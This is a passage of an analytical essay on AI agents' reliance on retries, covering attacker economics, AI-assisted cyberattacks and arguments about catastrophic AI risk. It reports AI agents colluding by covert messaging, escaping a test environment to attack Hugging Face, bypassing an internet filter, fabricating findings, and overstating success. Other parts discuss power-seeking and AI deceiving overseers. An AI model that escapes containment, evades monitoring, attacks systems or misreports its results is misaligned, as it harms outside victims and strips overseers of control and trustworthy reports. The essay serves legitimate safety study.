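These methods require accurate simulators, stable tasks, honest error reports and years of training. AI agents have some of these, but rarely all of them for the same job.

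A flight simulator can be accurate because an aircraft obeys known physics. A coding agent can have an equally accurate copy of its files, but copies of live systems and their customers are less accurate in the ways the last section described.

Pilots qualify on particular types of aircraft, and surgical operations of the same kind resemble one another. An agent may work with a different company's systems for each user, so its checklist has to be general. Even a general checklist could cover access tokens and backups, the two things the PocketOS agent had not checked.

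Agents are clearly weak at honest reporting, since those in Li's tests usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. A harness can log every command, so people can find near misses without relying on the agent's own account, but someone has to examine the logs and pass on the lessons. The AI Incident Database, which recorded the Replit deletion, draws largely on public reports, and most near misses never become public.

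Agents have an advantage in training. A hospital loses a surgeon's experience when the surgeon retires, while developers can copy whatever a model has learned into every copy of it. But the copies also share their blind spots. A second copy that reviews the first one's work may miss the same errors, just as a flooded basement disables both generators in it. Iyengar's language-model judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

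Staged commitment may be the easiest method to adopt because it depends more on the people who run the system than on the model. A harness can block a deletion until it has itself confirmed that a backup exists. Ontario's government could not make that kind of check on each operation. Someone other than the agent should also decide whether to proceed, because models often failed to hold back in the tests described earlier.

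## Why do many targets amount to many attempts for an attacker?

The car thief in the first section doesn't care which car opens, so each car on the street is another attempt. A surgeon, by contrast, has to save one particular patient, so success with someone else doesn't make up for a failure.

The same goes for someone who breaks into computer systems for money. Suppose an attack works on one target in 1,000. Against one named company, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. Against 1,000 companies, if the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is

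$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The attacker would need an attack more than 600 times as reliable to have a 63% chance against the named company. That usually requires knowing the company's defences and predicting to some extent how its staff will react. Trying the same company 1,000 times is a poor substitute, because the staff may notice an early attempt and fix the weakness. So an attacker who accepts any victim can do a lot of harm with little foresight, but still needs to plan to harm a chosen, well-defended target.

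### An hour per victim

Most people who neglect their computer security come to no harm, and Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained this by the attackers' costs. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, asked what happens to the cost $C(N)$ of attacking $N$ people when $N$ doubles. In a scalable attack, such as a mass email, $C(2N)$ is less than $2C(N)$, and often hardly more than $C(N)$. In a non-scalable attack, which takes effort on each person, $C(2N) = 2C(N)$. Either way, the attacker's takings are

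$$N \times Y \times \bar{V},$$

where $Y$ is the share of people who fall for the attack and $\bar{V}$ is the average amount that each victim loses.

One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If it just covered its costs, the same money would pay for an attacker to spend an hour on each of 386 people at the minimum wage. The spammer reached about 900,000 times as many.

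In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away a password) fooled 16% of recipients, and personalised ones fooled 72%. But a success rate 4.5 times as high makes little difference when an attacker who sends generic emails can reach 900,000 times as many people. An attacker who works by hand therefore has to pick people worth far more than average, and has to be able to tell who they are. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so nearly everyone else is not worth an hour of the attacker's time.

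*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes two further obstacles. An attacker usually can't see in advance who will be a profitable victim. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs, he has to find a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Gaining access also doesn't guarantee a profit. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, and a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

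### When attention gets cheap

Herley's argument depends on the price of that hour. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will change that price. In their simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. A model that finds simple flaws at low cost makes obscure programs worth attacking. It can also adapt an attack to each victim, which used to take a person's time.

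Carlini and colleagues also point out that unreliability, which keeps language models out of many jobs, matters little to an attacker with many targets. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. The researchers found that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025. In a search of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, language models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50.

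In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured in simulation what such an attack would earn. They ran an agent built on GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. None of the contracts had known flaws. The agent found a way to take money from two of them, a success rate of 0.07% per target. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each, and the simulated takings were $3,694.

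The $218 profit depended on both successes. One flaw was worth about $2,500, so finding only one of the two would have lost money. The costs also leave out the researchers' time. However, Xiao and colleagues report that the computing needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, and an attacker could screen out more unpromising contracts beforehand.

In Herley's terms this is still not a scalable attack, because attacking twice as many contracts costs twice as much. The agent did make each target cheaper to attack. Its cost of $1.22 per contract is about what ten minutes of work pays at the minimum wage, and few people could do the same work for that pay, but it is still about 150,000 times the cost of one spam email. Smart contracts are also unusually easy targets. Their code and balances are public, so the researchers could pick out in advance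 those with at least $1,000 at stake, and a successful attack yields money directly. Neither of the obstacles in Herley's 2016 paper matters much here. Attackers do compete for the same victims, though. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group with little skill compromised over 600 network security devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, with help from commercial AI services. The devices had weak passwords and their control pages were open to the internet.

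AI services wrote this attacker many step-by-step plans, with time estimates and expected success rates. But the attacker struggled whenever a victim's system differed from the plan, and moved on to an easier target when the defences were too strong. The campaign succeeded because there were so many devices to try. AWS doesn't say how many the attacker tried, so the actual success rate is unknown. AWS judges that a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is plausible but hard to check, since criminals automated password guessing long before language models existed.

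### Thirty chosen targets

An attacker with particular victims in mind can also spread the risk over several of them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

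If a handful means five of the 30 targets, the attackers had about a one-in-six chance of breaching each one. Assuming the attempts were independent, they were almost certain to breach at least one target, but would have failed about five times in six if they had needed a particular one.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen login details and the choice of what data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

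This qualifies Carlini and colleagues' point that errors matter little to an attacker, which holds when an automatic check can separate real successes from false ones. The smart-contract agent had such a check because the researchers could read its final balance, but the people behind GTG-1002 had to spend their own time checking results.

Outside experts doubted how independent Claude had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation "a hybrid model" and said existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer, thought parts of the account were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and NYU, found the attacks trivial and was more worried that an AI had largely coordinated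 them. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing.

Anthropic could see only what went through Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. Even so, it reported that people made most of the decisions that needed foresight, and none of the critics disputes that. Claude mainly supplied the repeated effort an attacker needs to pursue 30 targets at once.

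### Are the attempts independent?

The 63% figure assumes that success against one target is unrelated to success against the next. In practice, organisations use the same software, buy the same security products and make the same mistakes. The table shows four ways in which 1,000 targets could have an average success rate of 0.1%. In every row, the attacker averages one success.

| Why the average is 0.1% | Chance of at least one success | Average number of victims when there are any |
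|---|---|---|
| Every target has the same separate 0.1% chance | 63% | 1.6 |
| One target is wide open and the rest are secure | 100% | 1 |
| The attack has a 10% chance of working at all, and then works on 1% of targets | 10% | 10 |
| All targets rely on one defence, which has a 0.1% chance of failing | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The second row shows the opposite of what happened with repeated sampling, where very hard problems made extra attempts much less useful. An attacker who tries every target once benefits from differences between targets because one weak target is enough, whereas a user who wants a solution to one hard problem can't switch to an easier one.

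The last two rows show that a shared defence makes a break-in less likely, but when one happens, it affects many targets at once. On one problem in the smart-contract study, for example, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated money, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went on to attack many contracts with the same flaw.

Attempts are also no longer independent if the attackers share what they learn. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard security test in which each was supposed to work alone, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An outside investigation by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had worked out a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 went on to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gave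 no number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents had only one company to break into, so their advantage came from their number and from sharing. If one agent finds part of a solution, the others can start from there, much as someone opening the clicking lock keeps each digit she has found.

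Failed attempts can also help the defenders. Herley observes that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, and Anthropic says that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the whole campaign. By the formula for success before harm, the attacker succeeds first only 9% of the time, however many targets remain. An alarm that stays inside one company doesn't end the campaign, because the attacker goes on to the next company.

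Fixes spread too, so the attacker's chance of success depends on how many targets it can try before a fix arrives. If an attacker tries 100 targets a day and a fix reaches everyone after two days, the attacker gets 200 attempts and an 18% chance of at least one success, down from 63%. An attacker who can run 1,000 agents at once finishes before the fix exists. Some weaknesses also have no central fix. A software company can send an update to all its customers, but each owner of a device with a weak password has to change it.

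### What one victim can't see

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of seeing a certain kind of suspicious login attempt on an ordinary day. If it sees one, it has little reason to worry, because this happens about four times a year. But if 1,000 such companies pool their reports, they will normally count about ten a day and hardly ever more than 20. On a day when an attacker tries 50 of them, the count rises to about 60. Even if only one company in ten reports, the pool gets about six reports instead of the usual one. A count that high would happen by chance only about once every four or five years.

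Pooled information can also show which defences worked, whereas a victim knows only that its own failed. Amazon could see much more because the attacker behind the device campaign had left plans, victims' details and notes on a server that anyone could open. The notes recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed unneeded connections. From these notes and the list of victims, Amazon could tell that ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the campaign. Ideally, companies that fought off an attack would report it too, for the same reason that pilots report near misses.

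Amazon passed technical details to its partners, but warned that the usual lists of suspicious software would be of limited use because the attacker had relied on tools that security testers also use. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by GTG-1002, the authorities and industry partners. Its public report left out the technical traces that other companies could have looked for in their own records. The Stack quoted a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

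Defenders can also make attacks less profitable by setting up fake targets that look worth attacking, as Herley suggests. The smart-contract agent spent $1,738 for each success and took $1,847 on average. One convincing decoy for every ten real contracts would have raised the cost per success to about $1,910, so the attacker would have lost money. Convincing decoys cost money to make, and cheaper models would soon restore the profit. But a decoy also works as an alarm, because honest users have no reason to touch it, and its owner can warn other defenders after the first attempt.

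## What does reliance on retries imply for catastrophic risk?

A decoy catches attackers who try many ways into a system, because each failed attempt can raise an alarm. The same reasoning suggests some reassurance about far larger harms, because if an AI system succeeds mainly by retrying, people should notice its failures before it does anything irreversible.

### The argument from failed attempts

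AI systems might permanently take power from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks this worry into six premises. The first, which includes planning, is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as strategy or persuasion, understand what power over people would bring them, and pursue their goals by planning ahead with a model of how the world works. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do, that some systems will seek power in unintended ways, that this will permanently disempower nearly everyone, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to over 10% in May 2022.

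A system that gets by on retries seems to lack the planning that the first premise requires. The reassuring argument then runs as follows:

1. A system with weak foresight needs many attempts at anything difficult.
2. Nobody can reset the world after a failed bid for lasting power, and people who have seen one bid will be readier for the next.
3. People will probably notice a failed bid, because it has to interfere with things they use and guard.
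4. Once they notice, they can shut the system down, fix the weakness and build the next system differently.
5. So a system that needs many attempts will probably be stopped before one succeeds.

The formula for success before harm shows how much each step matters. Here the series of attempts ends when one fails and people notice and respond.

| Chance that a bid succeeds | Share of failed bids that people notice | Chance that the system succeeds before they stop it |
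|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | 2% |
| 1% | One in 100 | 50% |
| 50% | Half | 67% |

The argument works in the first row. It fails in the second because people miss most of the failures, and in the third because the system hardly needs to retry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, accepts the second and third steps. In *AGI Ruin*, first published in 2022, he writes that "You don't get 1000 failed tries" at an act large enough to change the world's course, because people will notice. But he concludes that any AI capable of such an act must have learned how elsewhere and be able to apply its skills far outside the conditions it practised in, so on his view the systems to fear are those that don't need retries.

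Carlsmith's premise is also of limited use here, because a system that lacks one of his conditions falls outside his argument but might still do great harm in some other way.

### Ways to avoid a visible failure

Harm can build up through attempts that are each too small to alarm anyone. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith imagines an agent that copies itself out of an AI company's computers and spreads across servers in one country. A second agent later does the same in another country, without contact with the first. Neither needs a plan to take over. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second gets going if the two are six months apart, but they may not if the gap is only days.

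Suppose these agents gain ten footholds a month, such as hijacked servers, and each month people close a fifth of those that were open at the start. The number of open footholds levels off at 50. If people can close only eight a month, however many are open, the number grows by two a month without limit, even if none of them is hard to close.

Trial and error can also shift power without any break-in. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how this could happen. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, because a vote is easy to measure. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano fears that systems that keep improving by retrying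 will get very good at whatever people can measure, including manipulation, while people gradually lose the ability to steer. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A system that retries well could contribute to this kind of catastrophe even if it plans badly.

A system may also practise parts of a large task where failure alarms nobody. If a bid for power needs ten steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, all ten succeed about 0.6% of the time. If ordinary work or simulation raises each step to 95%, the whole bid succeeds about 60% of the time on its first attempt. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects developers to build the first very powerful systems much as described here, by training them on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large projects. He sees this as a reason for hope,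 because AI could do valuable work without a sudden move into untested conditions. But it also weakens the claim that a bid for power can't be practised, although a system would learn little from practising the parts about how people will respond to the whole.

Agents' reliance on retries can also change as new systems are released. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already show much less of it, at least in games. Progress looks slower in open-ended work. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the research work that staff gave the agents. So in long tasks, these agents often depended on people as well as on retries.

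Misuse may not require an AI system to plan far ahead, because the user can do whatever planning the task requires, and an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is needs very little. A person working in private can also hide failed attempts that would attract attention if an AI system made them in public.

The argument from failed attempts is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system with weak foresight could openly seize power. It is much less reassuring about gradual harm, hidden practice, deliberate misuse or systems built a few years from now.

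### The first critical try

People also build AI by trial and error. They train a model, test it, find faults and change the training. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system do what people intend and keeping it from pursuing aims of its own against them. Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time people run a system able to kill everyone if its aims are wrong.

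Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but they have to do all their learning before building a stronger one. Whatever makes the weaker systems safe must then carry over to the stronger one, under conditions that nobody could test. Some faults may not show up until then. For example, a system that would seize power if it could has no reason to try while it expects to fail, so it may behave well in every safe test. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither, since other developers would soon catch up with the first.

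Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not visit it for repairs, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve how it charged its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a fix.

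He also describes Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour for eleven months, until an engine restart set off an explosion. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. NASA understood the physics of that spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inner workings of a language model.

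A critical try need not be alarming. Carlsmith points out in his 2024 essay that drinking from a bottle of water is one, because nobody learns from a fatal poisoning, but the water is almost certainly safe. The danger depends on how likely failure is and how much people can learn beforehand. The Moon landing worked the first time, he notes, because engineers had learned enough in similar conditions with lower stakes. He also suggests trying to avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could ever take over. He thinks this is harder when several systems might act together, because people will probably rely on some powerful systems to restrain others.

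Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky underrates what people can learn before it. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, including models that behave well to deceive their overseers. He argues that other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and that solving it would let them see and study the rest. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so safety methods never have to handle one huge jump in ability.

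In his 2026 post *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever thought people learn nothing from earlier systems, and says that they will not learn enough. Several people who replied concluded that the dispute is about how much people will learn. One wrote that the post's arguments could not settle how much of the learning would transfer.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe can depend mostly on problems that first appear at the critical try. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safe system requires solutions to five problems. Four appear in weak systems, and their fixes each have a 95% chance of still working at the critical try. The fifth appears only at that point, and people have a 30% chance of having guessed the right solution. The chance that all five solutions hold is about 24%. If the fifth problem had also appeared early, and its fix were as reliable as the others, the chance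 would be about 77%. Even a thousand more experiments on the first four problems could raise the 24% to 30% at most.

### Faults that trying doesn't reveal

Wentworth's essay is about why repeated attempts might fail even if AI improves slowly. In most fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. He argues that if this works for alignment, humanity will probably be fine, so research should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

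One such case is a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults and stop reporting others, and customers still suffer from the unreported ones. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. This method trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it rewards the model both for being right and for being wrong in ways people overlook.

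People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, test it thoroughly and share the plans without asking whether the design could be used to make a bomb. Some results also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal the damage to people's health.

Wentworth divides worlds where iteration works too sharply from worlds where it fails, because researchers can often make a hidden fault easier to see, for example by designing a test for deception. But developers take the point about hiding errors seriously. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company has tried not to reward or punish its models for what they write in their private reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He adds that OpenAI's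 ability to rely on this reasoning is declining, partly because models can now do more without writing their thoughts down.

### Learning by releasing

Developers have long argued that releasing AI systems step by step is a safety measure, because each release exposes faults while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI made this case in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the statement to an oil company's promise to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis, while carrying on as usual until then. The danger is that OpenAI will wait for conclusive proof of a crisis and never get it.

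Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes a related case with a bowling analogy. A child will probably miss the pins, but with bumpers along the gutters the ball will hit something. The essay proposes that developers give top priority to safeguards that let them notice a misaligned model and correct course, even if they can't solve alignment first. This strategy accepts that some attempts at alignment will fail, but it depends on the safeguards still working when a model is capable enough to interfere with them. Yudkowsky questions that assumption with his Viking example.

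By 2026, developers were saying that they needed evidence before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, too early for the company to have learned anything from a release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Pachocki wants developers to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs" and to let their confidence in safety limit how fast they scale.

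*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A case for training a new model is harder to make, because the model doesn't exist yet and the evidence has to come from weaker ones. The case therefore depends on the same unknown quantity as the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and that one is unlikely soon without help from stronger AI.

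### What the 2026 pauses show

The Hugging Face attack is the best recent test of whether a visible failure leads to correction. OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training.

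According to OpenAI's August statement, the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones. It also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it covers. Staff who receive a top-priority alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes are expected to stop the activity. By 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, was calling on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules.

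Anthropic also slowed some of its work, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

The companies made these expensive corrections within weeks, without waiting for final proof of danger, which counts against Astral Codex Ten's prediction. But OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so nobody can tell how much it would have done in response to the attack alone.

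Detection went much worse. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, and the company found out only after the attack. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. In terms of the table above, people responded firmly to the failure they noticed but had missed a long series of smaller ones.

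The fixes didn't prevent a second breach either. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The company detected this breach much earlier than the first, before it became an attack on anyone.

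Recoverable incidents like these provide evidence about monitoring, containment and whether managers will accept delay. The Hugging Face attack is also direct evidence that values taught in one setting can fail in another. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a rule against tricking people, but broke into systems in ways that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

Contained incidents are much weaker evidence about a system that could defeat its operators. After each incident, OpenAI could still stop its agents, read its logs and change its software. In an unrecoverable failure, the operators would lose those abilities, as Viking's engineers lost the use of the antenna. Suppose a company contained 100 incidents in a row. If the next were of the same kind, the company could be 95% confident that the chance of failing to contain it was below about 3%. That estimate would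 not apply to an incident in which the agents are far more capable or are trying to prevent containment.

Wildavsky's point that there is no learning without error still applies, but so does Perrow's doubt about systems in which small failures combine faster than anyone can intervene. Stopping a run within half an hour helps only if the harm takes longer than that to occur.

### Evidence that would change the estimates

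The argument from failed attempts would be stronger if developers planted unauthorised behaviour in their own systems and their monitors caught nearly all of it, including small and scattered cases. It would be weaker if new models reliably completed long, unfamiliar tasks on a single attempt, without practice and in settings less orderly than a game. A low share of human interventions in long tasks would also weaken it, as long as the agents weren't simply retrying more.

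To gather evidence about the first critical try, researchers could fix a fault in one model and check whether the fix still works, unchanged, in each stronger generation. Before training each model, they could also publish predictions of which new faults will appear. Christiano's view becomes more plausible if fixes keep working and few faults are unexpected, and Yudkowsky's does if each generation brings new kinds of fault that nobody predicted.

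Success on weaker systems would not reassure Yudkowsky much, since he expects the critical system to differ from them in the ways that matter. He would probably want a well-tested explanation of why the design ought to work, as spacecraft engineers have when they start. Better ways of reading a model's internal activity could supply part of that explanation if they revealed aims that researchers had deliberately trained into a model and that its behaviour did not show.

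Evidence about the companies is easier to collect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an open debate inside OpenAI about how fast it can safely go, and Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If a company stopped a profitable project because its safety case was too weak, while its competitors carried on, that would show it can act on a warning before anything goes wrong.
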